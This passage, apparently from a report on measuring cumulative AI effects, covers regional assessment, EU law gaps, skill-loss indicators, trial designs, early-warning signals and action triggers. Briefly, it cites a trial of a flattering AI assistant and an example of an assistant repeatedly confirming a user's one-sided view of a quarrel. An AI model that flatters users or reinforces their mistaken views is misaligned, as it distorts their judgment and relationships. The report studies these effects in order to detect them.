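Duinker and Greig wanted governments to assess whole regions, such as river basins, and to recover the cost from developers who use the results. Canada is moving partly in this direction. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada (2026) plans to use regional assessments to study cumulative effects and make project reviews more efficient. But the government has also proposed economic zones in which some projects would need no individual assessment, according to the law firm Davies Ward Phillips & Vineberg (2026). These zones would fit Duinker and Greig's plan only if a good regional assessment came first. They mention a framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in Ontario, that was developed but never put into practice.

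### How grouping the results can change the conclusion

An assessor who measures several indicators must decide how to combine them. Sutherland and colleagues studied this choice in a simulation of 909,000 hectares of British Columbia from 2012 to 2112. They used seven indicators, including the area of old forest, road density and spotted owl nesting habitat. They first grouped the indicators into four valued components that experts had chosen to match policy, then used a statistical method to regroup them into three factors.

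The overall results depended mostly on indicators of condition, such as how much old forest was left, when experts grouped the indicators, and mostly on indicators of pressure, such as roads, when the grouping was statistical. The two sets of results matched closely on where some impacts would occur and poorly on others. One reason is that the same indicator could fall under different headings. For example, power lines counted towards the condition of old forest in the experts' grouping and towards owl habitat in the statistical one.

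The hospital group could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it tests its radiologists without AI and expresses their scores as a percentage of their scores before the first tool:

| | X-rays | CT scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Rare conditions | 65% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the group requires at least 75% in every category, its radiologists pass when it sorts the scores by type of scan and fail when it sorts them by how common the condition is. The group should fix the categories before the test and publish all four scores, so that no one can choose the more convenient version afterwards.

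### Thresholds, responsibility and unknown projects

Thresholds for AI will often be as uncertain as those in ecology. Duinker and Greig quote a warning from the researcher Robert Ziemer that a supposed threshold is often only "the point at which the public becomes adequately alarmed and demands action". They accept that consultation can set limits for social and cultural components, but not for biological ones. For diagnostic skill, patients and doctors can choose together how well radiologists should be able to work during a failure, but how much practice that requires is a question of fact that consultation cannot answer.

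The hospital group has an advantage over most environmental regulators because it controls nearly all the pressures on its list. It can refuse a tool, end a contract or require practice. Nobody has such control over the pressures on a teenager's attention when the teenager uses a news feed, a video app, a companion chatbot and a homework assistant from four companies. Each company can show that its contribution is small, and no one is responsible for the total. A public authority would have to take on that responsibility, as Duinker and Greig recommend for regions.

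Future projects may be harder to foresee for AI than for construction, because a dam takes years to plan and build, while an update can change an existing tool's functions overnight. Suppliers may also keep their plans secret. Duinker and Greig report that assessors have been unable to obtain other developers' plans, as with the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta. They recommend requiring developers to share relevant plans, and studying several possible futures without trying to pick the likeliest. The hospital group could check whether its practice rules would still be sufficient if it added no more tools, if it added one, and if an update let the chest X-ray tool read every kind of X-ray.

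### How far EU law reaches

If the hospital group is in the European Union, it might expect the AI Act to require something similar. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, and how people will oversee it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

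However, Article 27 covers only uses listed in Annex III. A tool that analyses scans usually counts as high-risk under a separate category, medical devices, so even a public hospital would not need this assessment for its lung tool. It would need one for a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, which Annex III lists. That assessment would cover only that system and the people it might harm. The article does not require the hospital to assess the combined effects of its tools, though the hospital could do so voluntarily, using the information on how often it uses each system.

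Article 72 comes a little closer, because the provider of a high-risk system already on the market must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. But six tools can work together without technical fault and still leave radiologists with too little practice.

The Act's rules on systemic risk cover harm beyond a single user or hospital. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. These include foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole, which could in principle cover a widespread loss of skill. But each developer assesses only its own models, and the risk must stem from those models' advanced capabilities. A specialised tool for reading lung scans would not normally fall under these rules.

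The platform assessments under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act have the same limitation. Each of the largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks of its own service at least once a year, and again before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. National regulators and the Commission then publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. This report is the closest thing in these laws to a regional assessment, but it draws on the companies' own assessments and does not measure what one person experiences across all their services.

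Šucha considers this the main gap in AI governance. In his example, dozens of recommendation systems together shape the information people see each day, although any one of them would probably count as low-risk.

### Šucha's proposal and the objections to it

Šucha would add three tasks to SMACTR, an existing procedure for auditing algorithms. At the start, developers would map which other AI systems their users already deal with. They would then model how the combined effects might develop over time. Finally, they would estimate whether their own system could push a population past a critical level of exposure. He wants developers to revise these assessments regularly, because AI systems keep changing after approval.

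If a system adapts on its own, its developers would also state in advance how far it may change, keep records of its changes for auditors, and accept an automatic review when the system's effects approach a limit.

These proposals could repeat the Canadian failings. They put much of the work on individual developers, who want approval and can't see their users' other systems. The estimate of critical exposure also requires a threshold, and Šucha acknowledges that there are no established measures or thresholds for such effects. His plan for introducing the scheme partly addresses this problem:

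| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Measure people with different levels of AI exposure and test whether exposure predicts differences between them |
| 2–4 | Try out cumulative assessment with developers |
| 3–5 | Add the measures that prove valid to existing surveys |
| 5 onwards | Review and refine |

The trials with developers would begin before the first measurements are complete, so the early assessments would have little data to use. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive governance becomes weaker if the first phase finds no significant link.

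Cost is an obvious objection. If 100 developers each had to study how their system interacts with the other 99, they would examine each of the 4,950 pairs twice. One public assessment could avoid the duplication, but someone would have to pay for it. Šucha suggests estimating the economic value of capacities such as attention and independent judgment, much as a 1997 study valued the services of nature at $33 trillion a year. He expects the total to approach several per cent of world output but offers no calculation, so the figure can't yet justify any particular expense. The time needed is much easier to estimate for the hospital group. If it has 40 radiologists and tests each for half a day, it loses 20 working days.

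Delay can do harm too. The US Supreme Court complained that environmental statements kept getting longer and taking agencies more time, and Congress had already limited most statements to 150 pages in 2023. If the lung tool would find two more early cancers a month, a six-month review would delay the detection of 12. The group can avoid most of this delay by keeping its list of pressures and its test results up to date, so that each new proposal adds only one row. It could also start using the tool at one hospital while it completes the review.

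Attribution is the hardest of the three problems. There is no obvious way to divide the blame even in the simple hospital model, where all the causes are known. The chest X-ray tool covers 20% of scans and lowered skill by only 0.04 when it arrived first, while the lung tool covers 15% and would lower it by 0.14. Blaming the lung tool's supplier for the whole 0.14 would penalise it mainly for arriving late.

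But the group can act without settling who is to blame. It can set a minimum share of scans that radiologists must read unaided, and let departments and suppliers propose how to stay above it. It still needs to know that practice maintains the skill. If exhaustion were causing a decline, radiologists could keep getting worse even after the group rejected the sixth tool.

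## Measuring change after release: indicators, trials and triggers for action

To find out whether its practice rule works, the hospital group has to test its radiologists after the sixth tool arrives. It needs an indicator that would reveal a loss of skill, and it should decide beforehand how to respond to such a loss.

### Indicators for the four effects

| Effect | Indicator | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
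|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Share of old borderline cases that reviewers now accept | Mix cases from the first month into current work | Reviewers may remember the cases, or have good reasons to judge them differently |
| Dependency | Performance without the system | Withhold the system on randomly chosen cases | People may try harder when they know it is a test |
| Dependency | Time to restore service | Switch the system off and time the recovery | Overtime can cover a short outage |
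| Concentration of influence | Share of decisions that rest on one model | Count decisions by the model underneath each product | Different models can make the same errors |
| Weaker oversight | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Insert known errors into ordinary work | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Old cases are useful because they stay the same while the system changes. Suppose the messaging team's reviewers sent back 30 of 100 borderline replies in the first month, but only 12 of the same 100 two years later. Because the replies are the same, a better system can't explain the difference. The reviewers' new standard may still be sensible, for example if customers turned out not to mind a brisk tone, so someone should read the 18 replies they no longer send back and decide whether it is.

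Measuring what people can do alone requires a test without AI. Wu and colleagues found with logic puzzles that results achieved with AI overstate this ability. A questionnaire about trust can't replace the test, because people may rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time, as Ibrahim and colleagues note in their paper on overreliance.

The measured share of decisions that rely on one model depends heavily on definitions. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third party's and others as their own. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model and how many critical services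 depend on one provider or on closely connected ones. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often.

### Why small steps escape notice

Suppose a clinic's doctors find an adenoma in 28% of the colonoscopies they do without AI, as the Polish doctors did before their tool arrived. To detect a change in this rate, the clinic needs about

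n = 16·p(1 − p)/d²

cases in each of two periods, where d is the size of the change and p the average of the two rates. A comparison of this size has 80% power, which means that it would detect a real change of size d four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 28% to 22% needs about 830 cases per period. A fall from 28% to 27% needs about 32,000, because halving d quadruples the sample.

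If the rate falls by one point every quarter, the choice of baseline decides whether the clinic notices:

| Quarter | Rate | Loss since the previous quarter | Loss since the start | Cases per period needed to detect the loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 point | 1 point | 31,900 |
| 2 | 26% | 1 point | 2 points | 7,900 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 point | 3 points | 3,500 |
| 4 | 24% | 1 point | 4 points | 1,900 |
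| 5 | 23% | 1 point | 5 points | 1,200 |
| 6 | 22% | 1 point | 6 points | 830 |

With 830 cases a quarter, a comparison with the previous quarter has about a 7% chance of a significant result, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. The clinic could honestly report "no significant change" six quarters in a row while losing six points in total.

A large baseline sample reduces the number of later cases needed to detect a change. If the clinic knows its starting rate almost exactly, about 420 later cases are enough to detect the six-point fall. But it has to collect that baseline before the tool arrives, when few people see a reason to collect it.

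Checking every quarter also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to as much as 26% over six checks at the 5% significance level. The clinic might therefore wait for two bad quarters in a row before taking any costly step.

By the same formula, the messaging team would need about 300 planted errors in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. If it plants 30 a month, each period lasts ten months. Planting more would shorten each period but take more of the reviewers' time.

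### Designs that can show cause

A fixed baseline can show that performance has changed, but not that AI caused the change. For example, patients may be older than before, or staff more tired. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers need a comparison group that went through the same changes without it.

Introducing the tool at different sites on different dates, ideally chosen at random, can provide a comparison group. Suppose unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 74% at sites that have the tool and from 80% to 78% at sites still waiting for it. Something other than the tool caused the two-point fall at the waiting sites, so about four of the six points lost at the other sites can be attributed to the tool. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tool, accuracy would have changed by the same amount at all the sites.

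*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a trial across Brazil, uses this design partly because clinics are more likely to accept a trial in which every city eventually gets the tool. Over the 12 months to March 2026, four South Korean hospitals phased in a system that predicts cardiac arrest. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

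Companies sometimes stagger a tool's release for their own reasons. In 2023 the petition website Change.org gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to measure the tool's effect. They estimate that it generated over half of the petitions written by people who had access to it. The average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, and the median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110. Petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or reach ten signatures.

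Independent raters judged petitions to be better written and more persuasive, on average, when the writers had access to the tool. Reviewing petitions one at a time would therefore have shown an improvement and missed their growing similarity. But the comparison ended when Australians got the tool, so it could detect only effects that appeared within eleven weeks. Any staggered introduction has this limit, which is serious when measuring skills that fade over years.

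Keeping a group without the tool allows a longer comparison. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment in which 66 large firms gave a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The other half could still use ChatGPT, so the comparison group was not free of AI. The median worker also had only one close colleague with access, so the results may be a poor guide to teams in which everyone uses the assistant, where shared standards would be most likely to shift.

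A trial's comparison group can also become unreliable when people don't want to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it repeated an earlier study of how AI affects programmers' speed. Developers submitted tasks, which were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR considers its estimates of the speedup from AI unreliable and probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

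These refusals may be a sign of dependency, but they could also reflect how much time the tools save. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to tasks that the researchers choose. Recruiting the comparison group before people get used to a tool should also help.

Testing the same people repeatedly reduces the number of people needed, because differences between individuals no longer add noise to the comparison. If people's scores on two occasions have a correlation of ρ, the number needed is (1 − ρ) times the size of each group in a study comparing two separate groups. With a ρ of 0.7, 30 people tested twice can replace two groups of 100.

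Repeated tests still need a comparison group. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI over four weeks. The share of their messages that simply agreed with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, and they became worse at spotting fake items on their own. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study did not follow a group without AI, so the decline might have happened anyway, for instance because people got bored.

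Researchers can also withdraw the tool on purpose. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the plan for a British trial in which emergency departments and minor injury units switch a fracture-detection tool on and off in alternate months for six months. The trial's main outcome is unnecessary healthcare contacts, such as needless referrals to fracture clinics. The same design could reveal lost skill. At sites that start with the tool off, researchers could compare the first month with later months when it is off again. If staff miss more fractures in those later months but recover within weeks, a lapse of attention is a more likely cause than lost skill.

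Researchers can use outages to study what happens when people unexpectedly lose access to an AI tool. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and in the variability of returns. This link suggests that traders use the tool, but not that they trade worse without it.

### Testing a history of use

A provider can find some patterns before release by testing whole histories of use. Li and colleagues propose varying how often a user repeats a concern, the order in which they disclose things, whether they disagree, how long they pause between sessions and whether the assistant has memory. In the quarrel example, an evaluator could run the same three evenings with memory on and off. On the third evening, the simulated user says they would like to make up with the friend. An assistant that still insists the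 friend can't be trusted fails the test, even if every reply was polite.

They also want providers to report which settings they tested, because memory and hidden instructions can change how the same model behaves over several sessions. For studies of people, they recommend taking baselines, measuring repeatedly, following people after they stop using the system, and distinguishing between what the system does, how people use it and what happens to them.

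The three-week trial of flattering AI shows why that separation matters. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three AI styles or to no AI. People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral version. The time they spent with other people did not change measurably, so an indicator that tracked only that time would have missed the effect.

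The difference in satisfaction was about 0.2 standard deviations. For averages, the sample-size formula becomes 16/d², where d is the difference in standard deviations, so a simple comparison would need 400 people per group to detect a difference of this size. The trial had about 340 per group, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

### Early-warning signals

A system near a threshold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists look for this slowing in lakes and fisheries as a warning of collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the method's use in ecology to work by Scheffer, Carpenter and others.

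The tipping-point model of skill, in which c is the share of cases people hand over for convenience, behaves in this way. If an illness pushes someone's skill slightly below its stable level K, the gap closes at a monthly rate of

0.05 − 0.2·(1 + c − 2K)

| c | Stable skill | Recovery rate per month | Time to recover halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.150 | 4 months |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.114 | 6 months |
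| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 10 months |
| 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.028 | 24 months |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | No recovery |

As c rises from 0 to 0.20, skill falls by 15% but the recovery rate falls by 57%. The recovery rate is therefore a clearer warning sign than skill.

Ordinary ups and downs in skill can reveal the slowing without a deliberate disturbance. Because setbacks last longer, each month's skill is closer to the previous month's, and the effects of separate setbacks add up. As c rises from 0 to 0.20 in the model, the correlation between one month's skill and the next rises from 0.85 to 0.94, and the variance in skill more than doubles.

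Detecting this rise with 80% power takes about 425 months (35 years) of data at each level of c, by the standard formula for the uncertainty of such a correlation. Weekly tests would hardly help, because skill changes so little in a week. A company with 40 similar teams could in principle pool their results and need less than a year at each level. It could also measure recovery directly, by recording how long people take to regain their earlier performance after a long leave and checking whether that time is increasing.

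The signals also miss transitions. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) simulated systems approaching a threshold. The signals rose significantly in over 90% of runs when the system responded fast, but in only about 40% when it responded a fifth as fast. They were also less reliable when outside conditions changed quickly. Skill responds slowly and companies often introduce AI quickly, and both make the signals less reliable. If a firm raises c from 0.10 to 0.30 in one step, it passes the threshold with no gradual approach to detect.

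*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports that most early warning indicators fell before the second wave in European countries, although theory predicted they would rise. The paper's simulations suggest this happened because infections had too little time to settle after the first wave and conditions then changed too fast.

False alarms are common too. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on long records from nine lakes and found that most signals did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model correctly classified 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a critical transition but only 20% of those that were not. If 10 of 100 organisations were approaching a threshold, a detector with those rates would raise about 81 alarms,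 of which 9 would be real. When the data were scaled differently, the model correctly classified 77% of the records that were not heading for a transition but only 12% of those that were.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the signals as evidence about changing resilience rather than as forecasts of collapse. Slower recovery gives an organisation good reason to test skill more thoroughly, but is only weak grounds for withdrawing a system.

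### From indicators to triggers

An indicator protects nobody unless someone has to act on it. A trigger is a level, fixed in advance, that requires a particular action. Suppose the clinic knows its 28% baseline well and does 400 unaided colonoscopies a quarter:

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of missing a real six-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fall of 3 points | 9% | 7% |
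| Measured fall of 6 points | 0.4% | 50% |

Neither level is good enough alone. The clinic can attach a cheap action to the lower one, since false alarms will then cost little, and a more disruptive action to the higher one. A larger organisation might set the following triggers, with levels invented for illustration:

| Indicator | Who measures it | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
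| Old borderline cases accepted | An outside reviewer | 10 points above the start: discuss each case | 20 points above: return to the original written standard |
| Unaided performance | A testing team from another site | 3 points below the start: retest and add practice | 6 points below: add no new AI tasks |
| Time to restore service | Emergency planners | 4 hours: rewrite the manual procedure | 1 day: train more staff before expanding |
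| Decisions resting on one model | The purchasing department | 50%: compare its errors with a rival's | 75%: choose a model with different errors for new work |
| Planted errors caught | The quality team | Below 80%: shorten review sessions | Below 60%: halt expansion and return some work to people |

The organisation must also name who may halt expansion, and that person's budget or bonus should not depend on expanding. At NASA, the manager who imposed the O-ring launch constraint could also waive it. It is safer to end a halt only when the indicator recovers or someone outside the project gives written reasons for lifting it.

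Pausing expansion shouldn't require proof that AI caused the decline, because a pause is easy to reverse and a trial could take a year. Li and colleagues similarly accept reversible safeguards while better evidence develops, but want stronger evidence for restrictions that would take away a service users benefit from.

They also argue that the response should fit the problem. If an assistant keeps confirming one account of a quarrel, it should acknowledge uncertainty and invite alternatives. If it keeps using a mistaken assumption about the user, it should ask the user to correct it. Limiting the length of conversations would solve neither problem. Even sensible remedies need testing, since research on social media suggests that showing people opposing views can increase polarisation.

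### When the measure becomes a target

When a team's score on an indicator determines whether it can keep its tool, the team has a reason to improve the score by any means. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and a department that knows the date of a test outage may rehearse for it. A purchasing manager can count three brands that use the same model as three different models.

Tests that use planted errors should also measure how often reviewers reject sound items. A reviewer who rejects half of all items at random will catch half of the planted errors, but will also reject half of the sound items. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a score of zero, which is right for someone who isn't reading the items. For other indicators, it helps to choose test dates at random, replace test cases regularly and keep the people who measure separate from those who benefit from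 a good result. An organisation that replaces its test cases should use the old and new sets together once, to keep a fixed baseline for comparison.

### Privacy and access to data

Following people over time requires more personal data than checking single replies. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of safety work must not justify unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, asking for consent, and limiting how long the data is kept and who can see it. Employers face a similar problem, because staff who fear losing their jobs over a poor unaided score may avoid the test or prepare specially for it. Reporting only team results would reduce that fear, though it could hide one person's steep decline.

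Too much privacy protection can also make the evidence less useful. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, for instance, couldn't show how many people had the risky ones. A provider could calculate each user's change on its own computers and release only totals for groups, although outsiders would then need a way to check the calculation.

Outsiders often have no access to the data. The Centre for Future Generations says social media platforms have withheld it, and argues that simulated networks are no substitute for studying real ones. It wants new rules on AI to guarantee access for independent researchers from the outset. Financial regulators have a related problem, according to the Financial Stability Board, because many AI providers are outside their authority and the firms that answer voluntary surveys are not representative. The Board suggests adding a few simple questions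 to reports that firms already have to file.

Users hold some of the evidence. Li and colleagues propose that people should be able to report a harmful sequence of exchanges without identifying a single offending sentence. In the quarrel, no single sentence would stand out as harmful, but the person or a friend who reads the whole exchange might recognise the pattern.
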